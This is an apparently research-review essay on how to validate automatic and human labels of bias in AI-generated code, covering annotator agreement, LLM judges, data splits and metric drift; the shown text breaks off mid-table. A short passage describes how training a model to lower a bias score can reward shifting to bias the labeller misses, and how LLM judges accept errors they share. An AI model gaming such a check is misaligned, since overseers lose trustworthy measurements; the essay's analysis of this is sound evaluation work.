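Basha and colleagues tried to improve on yes-or-no labels by recording what kind of bias a snippet contains. Two of them labelled 784 snippets using six types of bias, and a snippet could have more than one type. The types were naming bias, threshold bias, proxy bias, stereotype bias (the program's logic links a trait to a group), demographic bias (group membership changes how the code treats people) and representational bias (the code gives a favourable label or opportunity to one group and leaves out the others).

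The two annotators practised on five batches of about 30 snippets, comparing their labels and refining the rules after each batch. They report reaching consensus on about 98% of the annotations, but warn that this is not a formal measure of inter-annotator agreement.

They found naming bias in all 784 snippets, stereotype bias in 439 (56%) and demographic bias in 407 (52%).

These are very probably the snippets on which Liu and colleagues tested BERT, since the sizes and function names match. The paper credits Huang and colleagues, but their design doesn't fit. Their 334 prompts, five models and five answers per prompt would give 8,350 functions, and they didn't need a test set because they trained no classifier.

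If this inference is right, the original annotators most likely called 317 of the 784 snippets biased and the other 467 acceptable. Then 40% of the snippets are biased under one rule and 100% under another, without either group making a mistake. The original annotators must have accepted at least 122 of the snippets that Basha and colleagues marked as stereotyped.

Basha and colleagues write that over 20% of the snippets labeled "unbiased" in the original data contained subtle bias, particularly in names and comments. But they also count naming bias in every snippet in their sample, so by their own count the figure should be 100%.

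#### Whose names were they?

Code counts as having naming bias if a name links a trait to an attribute, and `find_superficial_people(people, ethnicity)` already does this before the model writes anything. If the data are Liu and colleagues', the researchers wrote every function name and deliberately put a loaded adjective in each one. The models often repeated the adjective in variable names such as `sick_people`, but they were continuing the code they had been given.

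Basha and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset's construction may have affected the result, and they rechecked a sample of the naming labels. They still conclude that bias in AI-generated code is "predominantly semantic rather than structural", meaning it lies mostly in names and comments. These snippets can't support that conclusion. A fair test would need functions that the models named themselves.

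The annotators found only five cases of proxy bias, and this low count may have a similar cause. The annotation rules allow that label only when the code mentions no protected attribute, and Liu and colleagues' prompts always mention a demographic dimension.

#### How well did Gemini agree with the annotators?

Basha and colleagues then had Gemini 2.5 Pro label the code. The table compares its labels with the annotators'. Gemini's share of the 784 snippets is calculated from its precision and recall.

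| Type of bias | Annotators, 784 snippets | Gemini, same snippets | Automatic labels, all 7,840 | Gemini's precision | Gemini's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming | 100% | 100% | 98.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Stereotype | 56.0% | 69.6% | 70.0% | 77.8% | 96.6% |
| Demographic | 51.9% | 69.8% | 70.0% | 72.0% | 96.3% |
| Representational | 14.4% | 17.5% | 15.8% | 66.4% | 79.1% |
| Threshold | 14.4% | 19.0% | 19.1% | 74.5% | 98.2% |
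| Proxy | 0.6% | 4.8% | 4.6% | 2.6% | 20.0% |

Gemini's F1 score for naming bias is 1.00, but a program that printed "naming bias" every time would score the same. Kappa is undefined for this category because Gemini and the annotators both use only that label, so chance agreement is 100% and the formula divides zero by zero. Including the category raises Gemini's precision across all types from 72% to 82%.

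For proxy bias, Gemini flagged 38 snippets and was right about one, a precision of 2.6%. The recall of 20% is very uncertain because there were only five true cases, but the 37 false alarms are a clear problem. Basha and colleagues suggest that a model may flag a proxy wherever a correlation is plausible.

Stereotype and demographic bias are the most informative categories because they are neither universal nor rare. The reported precision and recall imply a kappa of about 0.64 for stereotype bias and 0.56 for demographic bias. Gemini rarely missed a case, but it flagged more than a third of the snippets that the annotators had cleared.

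Those false alarms probably explain why Basha and colleagues report that stereotype and demographic bias were much more common in the full dataset (70%) than in the 784 snippets that people labelled (52% to 56%). Liu and colleagues drew their test set at random from the full data, so the true shares should be within a few points of each other. Gemini's rate on the 784 snippets was already 70%. The rise seems to come from replacing the annotators with an automatic labeller, and the code itself may be no more biased.

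The abstract's figures for Gemini differ from those in the results tables. The abstract's precision of 84.0% and recall of 95.7% match the fourth of five prompt versions, while the final version reached 85.7% and 97.7%. The abstract also gives Gemini an accuracy of 80.14%, but the tables give about 91%. The 80.14% is probably a slip, because it appears in the tables as another model's score for the wording of its explanations.

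Even 91% is less impressive than it sounds. It is an average over the bias types, and a program that gave every snippet the same answers (yes to naming, stereotype and demographic bias, no to the rest) would average about 80%.

The prompt was also tuned on most of the snippets used to test it. Basha and colleagues revised it by checking Gemini's answers on 600 of the 784 labelled snippets. They kept the other 184 for validation but report only that agreement on those was above 90%. The per-type results cover all 784, including the 600 used to revise the prompt. The three open models did worse with the same prompt, with precision ranging from 48% for DeepSeek-R1 14B to 69% for Qwen3-Coder, but nobody had tuned it for them.

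Basha and colleagues compared explanations as well as labels. Each explanation had three parts: the code at fault, how it creates bias, and the impact. A text-matching program scored the similarity between Gemini's wording and the annotators' at about 81% on average. The impact part follows fixed templates that were also in Gemini's prompt, so some of the similarity is copied wording. Basha and colleagues acknowledge that the templates may have raised the score.

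### Errors shared by people and machine

Suppose that we could know the true label of every snippet. Let *a* be the share that the automatic labeller gets wrong, *h* the share that the annotators get wrong, and *b* the share that both get wrong. With only two possible labels, two wrong answers always match, so

$$\text{disagreement} = a + h - 2b$$

If the classifier and the annotators are each wrong about 10% of the snippets and their errors are independent, both are wrong about 1% of the snippets (*b*) and they disagree on 18%. If they are wrong about the same 10%, they never disagree. Both could be wrong about a quarter of the snippets in Liu and colleagues' test set and still disagree on only 4%, as they do, if their errors nearly always coincided.

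*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies measurement theory to language models used as judges, distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. Two labellers seldom make the same random error, but they can make the same systematic error almost every time, for instance when a classifier is trained on labels from annotators who all overlook proxies.

An experiment by Rabbi and colleagues may show this happening between two copies of a language model. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote code for 343 tasks, and other copies of the same model reviewed and repaired it over three rounds. The researchers then ran their tests, whose results the reviewers never saw. The share of biased code fell from 48.4% to 16.9%. Education bias fell from 18.1% to 0.9%, but bias by employment status only fell from 22.2% to 16.6%.

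Rabbi and colleagues think the model wrote these conditions, and the reviewer accepted them, because employment and income go together in the real world. They didn't test that explanation, and the reviewer may have been right in some tasks, since Rabbi and colleagues themselves list employee status as relevant to social benefits. Human annotators also know that employment and income are related, and could easily accept the conditions for the same reason. The tests flagged the code because they only compare outputs, whether or not a condition seems reasonable.

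*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) describes reliability as agreement between two very similar ways of measuring a trait, and validity as agreement between two very different ways. In one of its examples, schoolchildren's ratings of each other's courtesy and honesty had a correlation of 0.74. The courtesy ratings had a correlation of only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy, so the scores depended more on the method than on the trait.

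By that standard, the 96% agreement in the 2023 study is closer to reliability than to validity, because the classifier learned its rule from the same annotators. Agreement between the annotators' labels and a test that runs the code would be stronger evidence of validity, and agreement between those labels and the code's effects on real applicants would be stronger still.

An automatic measure can also become better than the human judgements that first supported it. Cronbach and Meehl's example is the thermometer. People first trusted it because it roughly agreed with what felt hot or cold, but it proved more consistent than touch. It gave nearly the same melting point for every sample of a material, and physicists later explained why it worked. Tests that run code are a first step in that direction. If the code gives different answers for two applicants who differ only in gender, an annotator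 who saw no dependence on gender was wrong. But to measure unfairness as a thermometer measures temperature, a bias score would have to predict something beyond its own labels, such as which models' hiring code turns away more qualified people from one group.

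## How must human labels be collected to make a fair test?

Agreement between a classifier and its annotators depends partly on how the annotators worked. If they see the classifier's label first, or discuss difficult snippets before anyone measures agreement, the agreement figure goes up without the classifier improving. Most experiments on these effects used text, such as tweets and chatbot conversations. The findings probably apply to code too, though annotators may be less easily influenced when they apply a mechanical rule about code than when they judge offensiveness.

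### Writing the rule

Annotators need a written rule that settles borderline cases, and a short definition won't do. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, divided 60 annotators at random into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. (Fleiss' kappa is a chance-corrected measure for more than two annotators.)

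| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Giving annotators only the short definition was no better than giving them none. Röttger and colleagues think those with only the definition fell back on their own views.

"Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks" calls labelling "descriptive" if it asks what annotators believe and "prescriptive" if it asks them to apply someone else's rule. Liu and colleagues' question about valid demographics was prescriptive, and so are the rules about changed outputs. Prescriptive labelling has the advantage that readers can see the rule and object to it.

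For biased code, the guidelines should rule on cases like these, with an example snippet for each:

- an age limit that the law requires
- a group's name in a comment or a list of form options
- a compliment to one group
- a postcode or surname that might stand in for ethnicity
- code that names a group but would crash

### The prompt or the completion?

The rule also has to specify which text the annotators are judging. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) showed people the earlier turns of a chatbot conversation but asked them to rate the safety of the chatbot's last reply, which was highlighted.

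The same layout would work for code, with the prompt in grey and the model's own lines highlighted. Otherwise annotators may blame the model for words that the researchers wrote. Annotators still need to see the prompt, because a check for "White" is hard to interpret without knowing that the request was for sporty people. Researchers could also collect two labels, one for the prompt and one for the completion, but this would take more work.

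The classifier and the annotators should see the same text, because context can change the labels. Maarten Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive if they knew its likely dialect, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). If only the annotators see the prompt, some of the disagreement will come from the classifier's missing information rather than its judgement.

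### Piloting and revising

A pilot shows where the labelling rule is unclear. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested their labelling scheme for community conversations with 15 people and 19 quotes, and a second scheme with 20 people and 20 quotes. Agreement was low to medium, which they accepted because the task was subjective. In the main study, they used quotes on which nearly everyone had agreed to check that annotators understood the task.

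With a prescriptive rule, low agreement in a pilot is a problem to fix, because either the annotators misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were inadequate. In the second case, Röttger and colleagues recommend revising the guidelines. Basha and colleagues used practice batches for this purpose.

The pilot snippets should stay out of the final test, because the annotators have already discussed them. Researchers should finalize the labeling rule before they look at the classifier's errors. If they rewrite it each time the classifier and the annotators disagree, they may fit the human standard to the classifier.

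### Labelling independently and blind

In their main experiment, Schroeder and colleagues measured how seeing a model's answer first affects annotators. They hired 410 crowd workers to mark the themes in quotes from community conversations, with five people per quote. Some worked alone and others saw labels suggested by GPT-4.

| | Annotators worked alone | Annotators saw GPT-4's labels |
|---|---|---|
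| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people also chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's average F1 score against the majority labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |

GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns. The F1 score comes from the version that listed the suggestions as plain text. The suggestions also changed the apparent content of the conversations, with quotes about basing vaccine decisions on data rising from 4 to 19. Annotators who saw suggestions were no faster but reported more confidence in their answers.

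The annotators were crowd workers on a deliberately ambiguous task, and Schroeder and colleagues note that specialists might resist suggestions better. Even so, asking people to "review" a classifier's labels isn't an independent check, however many people do it.

Annotators shouldn't know which model wrote a snippet. Someone who expects GPT-4 to be fairer than Codex might judge its borderline snippets more leniently. The resulting errors would differ between models, which can distort a ranking. Presenting all the models' snippets in random order helps hide the source, though an annotator may still recognise a model's style.

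### Measuring agreement before discussion

Inter-annotator agreement is useful because it estimates how often another careful person, working alone, would give the same label. Agreement measured after the annotators have discussed their labels no longer estimates this. Suppose one pair agrees on 70 of 100 snippets and another pair on 95, and each pair then discusses its disagreements until all are settled. Both pairs now agree on all 100 snippets, though in either pair one confident person may have decided every disputed label.

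So researchers should save the labels annotators give before discussion and calculate agreement from them. Discussing the labels afterwards catches oversights and can improve the final labels, but a consensus figure like Basha and colleagues' doesn't measure inter-annotator agreement.

The expert labels in the DICES collection have a similar limitation. One expert gave each label and a pool of five others verified it. If the verifiers saw the first label, as "verified" suggests, they were in much the same position as the crowd workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions.

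### How much a majority vote helps

After measuring agreement, researchers usually need one final label per snippet. They can take a vote or hand the disputed snippets to an expert. A vote works well if the annotators make different mistakes. Suppose three annotators each label 80% of snippets correctly and their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

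$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896$$

When three annotators each label 80% of snippets correctly and make their errors independently, their majority vote is right on 89.6% of snippets. If all three are wrong about the same 20%, the vote's accuracy stays at 80%.

The next table adds a case in between, where half of each annotator's errors fall on snippets that fool everyone.

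| Errors | Agreement between two annotators | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 68% | 89.6% |
| Half shared | 82% | 86.9% |
| All shared | 100% | 80% |

The panel that agrees most has the least accurate vote.

Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) point out in *Dealing with Disagreements* that majority labels can also contradict each other when different people label different items. Even if every annotator is consistent, one panel may find a phrase hateful and another may not. Liu and colleagues avoided this by using the same three people for every item.

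### Annotators who trained the classifier

Those three people also supplied the training labels, so any quirk the classifier learned from them would count as correct in the evaluation.

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, tested how well models handle examples by writers who are not in the training data. They trained BERT-Base, the model behind Liu and colleagues' classifier, on three datasets written by crowd workers. On one set of science questions, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower for questions by five new writers than for a random test set of the same size. Results on the other two datasets were mixed. Harder questions don't seem to explain the whole drop, because on two of the datasets accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points once the training data included a few examples by the same writer. Geva and colleagues recommend that nobody contribute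 to both the training set and the test set.

The annotators in that study wrote the questions themselves, so the models could learn each person's writing style. Liu and colleagues' annotators only labelled code that models had written, so the classifier could learn only how they interpreted the labelling rule. Its score would therefore probably drop less when tested on labels from a new panel.

The most informative design gives a fresh panel the written rule and some snippets that the original panel has also labelled. Suppose, for example, that:

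- the classifier agrees with the original panel on 96% of them
- the two panels agree with each other on 88%
- the classifier agrees with the fresh panel on 87%

The classifier agrees with the new panel almost as often as the original panel does, so the problem is mainly the rule, which the two panels read differently. If the panels had agreed on 99%, the classifier would have agreed with the new panel on at least 95%, because its 4% disagreement with the original panel and the 1% disagreement between panels can at most add up. Either result would be more informative about the classifier than another round of labels from the people who trained it.

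### Inter-annotator agreement as a benchmark

Whether 87% agreement between a classifier and human annotators is good depends on how often the annotators agree with each other. Researchers often treat agreement between annotators as a ceiling for a classifier, but *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) showed in simulations that a model can exceed it, especially when the annotators are noisy.

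For example, any two of the three annotators with independent errors agree on 68% of snippets, but a perfect classifier agrees with each of them on 80% and with their majority vote on 89.6%, because the vote removes some individual mistakes.

For the same reason, it is easier than it sounds for a classifier to beat the annotators' agreement with each other. Take a fourth person who is also right 80% of the time, with independent errors. This person agrees with the majority of the other three on

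$$0.8 \times 0.896 + 0.2 \times 0.104 = 73.8\%$$

of snippets. A classifier that agrees with the majority on 71% has beaten the 68%, yet it is a worse match than another ordinary annotator would be. Comparing it with a panel member would be unfair in the other direction. Each member agrees with the majority on 84%, because their own vote counts towards it.

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) argues that accuracy against combined human labels can serve as a lower bound on true accuracy. The perfect classifier's score of 89.6% against the vote is consistent with this, since its true accuracy is 100%. But the bound fails if a classifier has learned the annotators' mistakes.

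#### Comparing a model with one person at a time

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the idea of the extra annotator into a statistical test. The test needs at least three annotators, and they suggest using 50 to 100 items.

1. Leave out one annotator, say Ann.
2. On each item, check whether the model or Ann matches more of the remaining annotators. If Ben and Caro both say "biased", whoever also says "biased" does better. If Ben and Caro split, it is a tie.
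3. Test whether the model does at least about as well as Ann overall. The model gets a small allowance because it is cheaper than a person.
4. Repeat for Ben and Caro. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of the annotators.

This version needs the same people to label every item. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement in *AltRA-Test*. They repeatedly draw three human labels per item, replace one with the model's label, and check how much agreement falls. By default, the model passes if disagreement rises by no more than a tenth, allowing for chance.

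They tested 18 language models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35%) with the standard prompt, and in 95 (47%) with the best prompt for each. Results varied widely by task, from one dataset of restaurant reviews where every model passed to several others where none did. In 49 of the 71 passes, swapping in the model's label raised the panel's agreement.

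Omar and colleagues could check the test itself on one image dataset because its correct answers were known. Human annotators were right 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test works when people are mostly right. The test can't detect a bias that the model and the annotators share, and Omar and colleagues acknowledge that this limits every test based on human labels. They also advise against using the test when Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between annotators, is below 0.2.

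With the three individual votes on each snippet, researchers could run either test on Liu and colleagues' classifier.

### Quality control with 180 crowd workers

Larger panels need some protection against careless work. Mousavian, Abbasiantaeb and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Rankings*, had 180 crowd workers label 893 passages from search results as biased towards men, biased towards women, or neutral. They took several precautions:

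- They accepted only adults in the UK, the US or Australia who had completed at least 5,000 tasks with an approval rate above 98%.
- The workers got a written guideline with examples of each kind of bias.
- Each batch contained one test question with a clear answer, in a random position. The researchers discarded the work of anyone who got fewer than 80% of these right.
- Three people labelled each batch, and the majority decided. If all three chose different labels, an expert labelled the passage.

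The test questions were a weaker filter than the 80% figure makes them seem. Three people for each of the 54 batches makes 162 places, which doesn't quite match the 180 workers, but the typical worker can have done only about one batch and so seen one test question. Someone guessing at random among the three labels would get that question right a third of the time. Five or six test questions per person would have caught far more guessing. Even then, clear questions identify people who aren't paying attention, but not people who miss subtle bias.

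Fleiss' kappa among the annotators was 0.575, which is moderate. The best language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had a Cohen's kappa of 0.572 with the final labels. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because an outside person of equal skill would normally agree with the majority more than with single annotators. The model was therefore probably a little worse than another crowd worker, even though it had an advantage because Mousavian and colleagues wrote the human guideline to align with the model's instructions.

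### Does it matter who the annotators are?

The choice of annotators affects labels of harm. Sap et al. (2019) found that classifiers trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English, and they traced part of the problem to the annotators.

In one study from *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), 641 people in the US rated the same 15 posts and answered questions about their beliefs. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate the posts with anti-Black content as less offensive (*r* = −0.51). The correlation with conservative politics was weaker (−0.37). Women gave higher ratings than men, by about a third of a standard deviation, and Black annotators gave higher ratings than white ones by a similar amount.

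By these figures, racist beliefs account for about a quarter of the variation in ratings, and gender and race for less than 3% each. A panel balanced by gender and race may therefore still have unbalanced views. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six people rating each post. The effect of racist beliefs was in the same direction but smaller.

The DICES collection allows a comparison between experts and a broad public. Aroyo and colleagues recruited 123 US raters from different age and ethnic groups, had each rate all 350 conversations, and removed 19 raters for poor work. The experts' label differed from the raters' majority label on 34% of conversations. The experts chose "unsafe" and the majority "safe" in 30%, and the reverse happened in 4%. The share of conversations labelled unsafe would therefore be about 26 percentage points lower with the public's labels than with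 the experts'. That difference is several times larger than any gap between Liu and colleagues' classifier and their annotators on a model's overall score.

(The two groups also had different jobs. The experts write the safety guidelines, and the raters answered 16 separate questions, any one of which could make a conversation unsafe.)

### Disagreement as noise or as information

Researchers usually treat disagreement between annotators as noise, which they reduce with better guidelines and then remove by a vote. Plank (2022), in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, objects that this assumes a single true label, when people may hold different views or a question may have several plausible answers. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) adds that majority votes suppress minority perspectives, particularly on toxicity and safety.

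Low agreement is common in subjective labeling tasks. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports kappas of 0.27 for a well-known emotion dataset and 0.46 for a hate speech dataset.

Suppose three annotators label 100 snippets. All three call 20 of them biased, another 30 get one "biased" vote each, and the remaining 50 get none. Under majority vote, the Code Bias Score is 20%. If each snippet counts by its share of "biased" votes, the score is 30%. Which score is better depends on the 30 single votes. If they come from all three annotators and change when people label the same snippets again, they are mostly noise. If they all come from the one annotator who knows which postcodes are mostly Black, majority voting discards the most valuable labels in the set.

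To tell these cases apart, researchers need each annotator's labels, linked to an anonymous identifier. Showing annotators some snippets twice also helps. Hashimoto, Bernstein and their co-authors use each annotator's consistency with their own earlier answers to separate stable opinions from noise.

Individual labels can also improve a classifier. Davani and colleagues used 27,665 social media posts that 18 people had labelled for hate speech, with about three people labelling each post. They trained one model to predict each person's label and took a vote of the predictions. Its F1 score was 59.5, compared with 57.3 for a model trained on the majority labels. For six emotions in another dataset, the method did better on only two, or four after they dropped annotators who had given few labels. The gain in accuracy is therefore uncertain, but the model was better at predicting which posts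 people would disagree about. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes several that learn from each annotator separately. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) uses similar results to argue for publishing individual labels.

When annotators disagree about labels for a code classifier, the right response depends on the question they were asked. Whether the output changes when gender changes has a correct answer, so a dissenting label is usually a mistake. But annotators can be truly divided over whether the code is unfair, and a majority vote can hide that. Omar and colleagues simulated annotators from a larger and a smaller group with different views, and a model that followed the larger group usually passed their test. They suggest testing the model separately against each group, which is possible only if researchers know who gave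 each label.

### Panels of programmers

The annotators in studies of biased code have mostly been people who can program. Liu and colleagues used computer science postgraduates, and Huang and colleagues did the annotation themselves. This is sensible when the labeling rule is about what the code does, since someone who can't follow the logic can't apply the rule.

Programming skill is less relevant to judging whether the treatment is fair. Davani and colleagues cite a study in which people from the communities discussed in gang-related tweets drew on their own experience and labelled the tweets differently from graduate students. They also cite evidence that feminist and anti-racist activists systematically disagree with crowd workers about hate speech. Similarly, someone who has taken time off to care for a child may recognise a problem that a postgraduate misses in a hiring function that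 penalises gaps in employment.

Replacing the programmers with experts in discrimination might not be enough. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) cites earlier findings that experts and crowd workers are prone to similar biases, and that women are more likely than men to label a post about gender as sexist. Röttger and colleagues recommend diverse annotators even for prescriptive labelling, because no guideline covers every case.

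One solution is to divide the work. Programmers could first describe in plain words what each function does, such as "rejects applicants who have been out of work for more than a year", or the description could come from a test that runs the code. A wider panel, including people whom such a rule would affect, could then judge whether the rule is fair, without having to read any code. The descriptions would need checking, because a programmer may not recognise a proxy for a protected trait.

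## Does agreement hold for new models and new kinds of code?

An agreement figure describes one labeller on one set of snippets. A classifier that agrees with people about CodeGen's code may agree with them less about a newer model's code, or about functions with a different purpose. The random split that Liu and colleagues used to test their classifier gives little evidence about either case.

### Answers to the same prompt on both sides of the split

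Each model answered each prompt ten times, and a random 70% of all answers went into the training set. A test snippet therefore has nine siblings (other answers by the same model to the same prompt), and on average about six of them are in the training set. The chance that none of them is there is about

$$0.3^9 \approx 0.00002$$

So almost certainly none of the 784 test snippets came from a prompt that was new to the classifier.

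Siblings share the whole prompt and often much of the answer too. In their supplement, Liu and colleagues list the groups that a model named for each adjective, and seven of its ten answers for "stylish" people name White. The rest of the function hardly varies, so those seven snippets are probably near-copies. If one of them is in the test set, the chance that at least one of the other six is in the training set is 99.9%. (The supplement doesn't name the model behind this list, but the others probably repeat themselves in a similar way.)

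Part of the classifier's 96% accuracy could therefore come from test snippets that closely resemble training snippets. It is hard to say how much, because the rule is simple, and a classifier that learned from snippets about "stylish" people that "White" means biased will also be right about "sporty" people. The random split is a poor test of rarer cases, such as an occupation that no training snippet mentions.

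Researchers can avoid the overlap by keeping related snippets together when they split the data. The 2023 labels would allow several versions:

| Held out for testing | Snippets in the test set | New to the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 39 of the 392 prompts | 780 | the combination of adjective and dimension |
| 5 of the 49 adjectives | 800 | the adjective |
| 1 of the 8 dimensions | 980 | the dimension and most of its group names |
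| 1 of the 2 models | 3,920 | the model's way of writing code |

Accuracy would probably drop most if a whole dimension, such as political views, were held out of training, because the classifier would have to recognise "libertarian" as the name of a group without having seen the word in a labelled snippet.

Liu and colleagues applied their classifier to models outside the training data, Codex and later GPT-4, but compared only the totals, which can match even when many of the labels differ.

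Sun and colleagues trained a small detector for biased reasoning on reasoning from four models and tested it on five others, where its accuracy was 86%. The two groups weren't fully independent, because Qwen3-32B was in the training group and its smaller relatives Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B were in the test group. The labels also came from GPT-5.1, which had matched people's labels on only 82% of a sample.

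### Equally biased models, different scores

A labeller's sensitivity can change from model to model even if it treats each kind of bias in the same way every time. Suppose it catches 95% of the snippets that use a protected attribute openly but only 10% of those that use a proxy, and wrongly flags 5% of unbiased snippets. Two models each write 1,000 snippets, of which 300 are biased:

| | Model A | Model B |
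|---|---|---|
| Openly biased snippets | 280 | 200 |
| Snippets biased through a proxy | 20 | 100 |
| Openly biased snippets flagged | 266 | 190 |
| Proxy snippets flagged | 2 | 10 |
| Unbiased snippets flagged | 35 | 35 |
| Code Bias Score | 30.3% | 23.5% |

Model B looks almost 7 points better because more of its bias is the kind the labeller misses. The labeller is right on 90% of the 2,000 snippets, so someone who checked only the pooled accuracy would see nothing wrong.

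Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives a formula for the error in such a comparison. For model *j*, let *pⱼ* be the true share of biased snippets, *αⱼ* the share of unbiased snippets that the labeller flags, and *βⱼ* the share of biased snippets that it misses. The net error in the model's score is

$$b_j = \alpha_j(1-p_j) - \beta_j\,p_j$$

and the measured gap between models A and B is wrong by *b*<sub>A</sub> − *b*<sub>B</sub>. In the table, the net error is +0.3 points for A and −6.5 points for B.

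Crayton's own data compare prompts instead of models. Six language models answered questions about invented cities, films and scientists under six different prompts, and a program labelled whether each answer made an unsupported claim. On a balanced sample of 288 answers, the program's F1 score was 0.916, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% (1 of 38 answers) under one prompt to 33.3% (7 of 21) under another. These counts are small, so the differences between prompts could be due to chance.

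A comparison on 300 matched cases gives firmer evidence. The program found a gap of 9.3 points between two prompts, while the reference labels gave 2.3, an overstatement of 7 points (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 12.8). Two other comparisons had the same direction under both sets of labels. The reference labels came from another language model, Mistral Large 3, so the study measures disagreement between two automatic labellers, not error against human annotators.

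*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) avoided that weakness by using exam questions with known answers. It scores a judge by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, its score was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B, a difference too large to be chance. For maths questions the scores were closer (0.52 and 0.40), and chance could explain the gap.

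*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies one cause of such differences. A language model used as a judge tends to overrate weaker models, especially those from its own family, because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given too. The paper therefore recommends checking each combination of judge and model against known answers. The same tendency may also explain why GPT-3.5-turbo left some biased conditions in its own code when it reviewed that code in Rabbi and colleagues' study.

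### How generated code has changed

The snippets of 2023 were short. In most of them a loop compared each person with one value, and the label depended on that value. Later studies ask for functions that weigh many things at once. Here is a condition from Sun and colleagues' study, placed in a shortened admissions function:

```python
score = 0
if applicant.GPA >= 3.5:
    score += 2
if applicant.gender == 'male' or applicant.race in ['minority', 'underrepresented']:
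    score += 1
```

A classifier now has to find one biased line among ordinary ones, and in long functions it may not reach that line. BERT-Base reads at most 512 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so researchers have to cut or split anything longer. Sun and colleagues' detector read only 300 tokens of each piece of reasoning. If annotators read the whole text and the classifier reads only the beginning, some of their disagreement comes from what they read rather than how they judge it.

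Newer models also refuse more often. Du and colleagues write that current models usually reject requests such as `find_disgusting_people`. For their own tasks, they count any answer that leaves out the sensitive attributes as a refusal. By that definition, GPT-4o and Mistral always refused to use race in hiring, while CodeGemma refused to use gender in only 23% of its medical functions.

Refusals can raise agreement even if the labeller is no better. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are refusals that everyone labels unbiased, and the labeller agrees with the human annotators on 80% of the other 40. Overall agreement is then 92%. Refusals written in prose are also a new kind of text for a classifier trained on code. "I can't write a function that calls Hispanic people disgusting" contains the name of a real group and an insulting adjective, so the classifier might well flag it as biased.

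Newer models may also be biased in ways that labellers don't look for. If developers train models to avoid explicit conditions on gender or ethnicity, more of the remaining bias could come from conditions on postcodes, surnames or gaps in employment. This is a guess, but if it is right, a labeller that searches for protected attributes would miss a larger share of the bias in newer models.

Du and colleagues didn't test their warning that "previous classifiers may become ineffective", although it would take little work to run the public 2023 classifier on the 200 snippets that their evaluators labelled. (They attribute the classifier to Huang and colleagues, but their description fits Liu and colleagues' work.) The classifier would probably do badly, because the functions are very different from its training data. That test wouldn't show how well the classifier works on code that new models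 write for the old prompts. The close totals for Codex and GPT-4 suggest that it may work reasonably well there, so the change of task is probably a bigger problem than the change of model.

### After someone has used the score to reduce bias

A bias score becomes harder to trust once developers use it to select or train less biased models. Suppose a labeller with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% checks 1,000 snippets, of which 300 are biased. It flags 270 of those and 35 unbiased ones. If a developer discards everything it flags, the remaining 695 snippets have a Code Bias Score of 0%, but 30 of them (4.3%) are biased. Training a model to lower its score has a similar effect that is harder to see, because it rewards any change that does so, including a switch to forms of bias that the labeller misses.

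If the true rate of bias falls, so does the classifier's precision, the share of its warnings that are correct. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) estimates that 63% of the best judge's warnings about medical decisions would be correct if 5% of the decisions were faulty, but only 25% if 1% were.

So people need to label a fresh sample of the new code, including snippets that the automatic labeller passed. Sun and colleagues' results show why. Their repair method rewrites reasoning that their detector flags and has the model write the code from the new version. According to the text check they took from Du and colleagues, this cut the share of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's programs that were biased from 58% to 9%. They also tried it on 32 of Ling and colleagues' tasks, which involve other decisions and other attributes, such as religion and marital status, and the share fell only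 from 60.0% to 54.4%. If these last two figures each come from 320 programs, chance could explain the whole drop.

The method may not transfer to unfamiliar tasks, or part of the large drop on familiar tasks may have come from code that the text check no longer classifies correctly. Sun and colleagues report no human labels for the repaired code, so their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

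Their main finding has the same weakness. When models reasoned before coding, the average bias rate fell from 64% to 40%. Nearly all of that fall comes from four of the nine models, and those four also began to write much worse code:

| | Bias rate without reasoning | Bias rate with reasoning | Code quality without reasoning | Code quality with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 78% | 21% | 0.47 | 0.14 |
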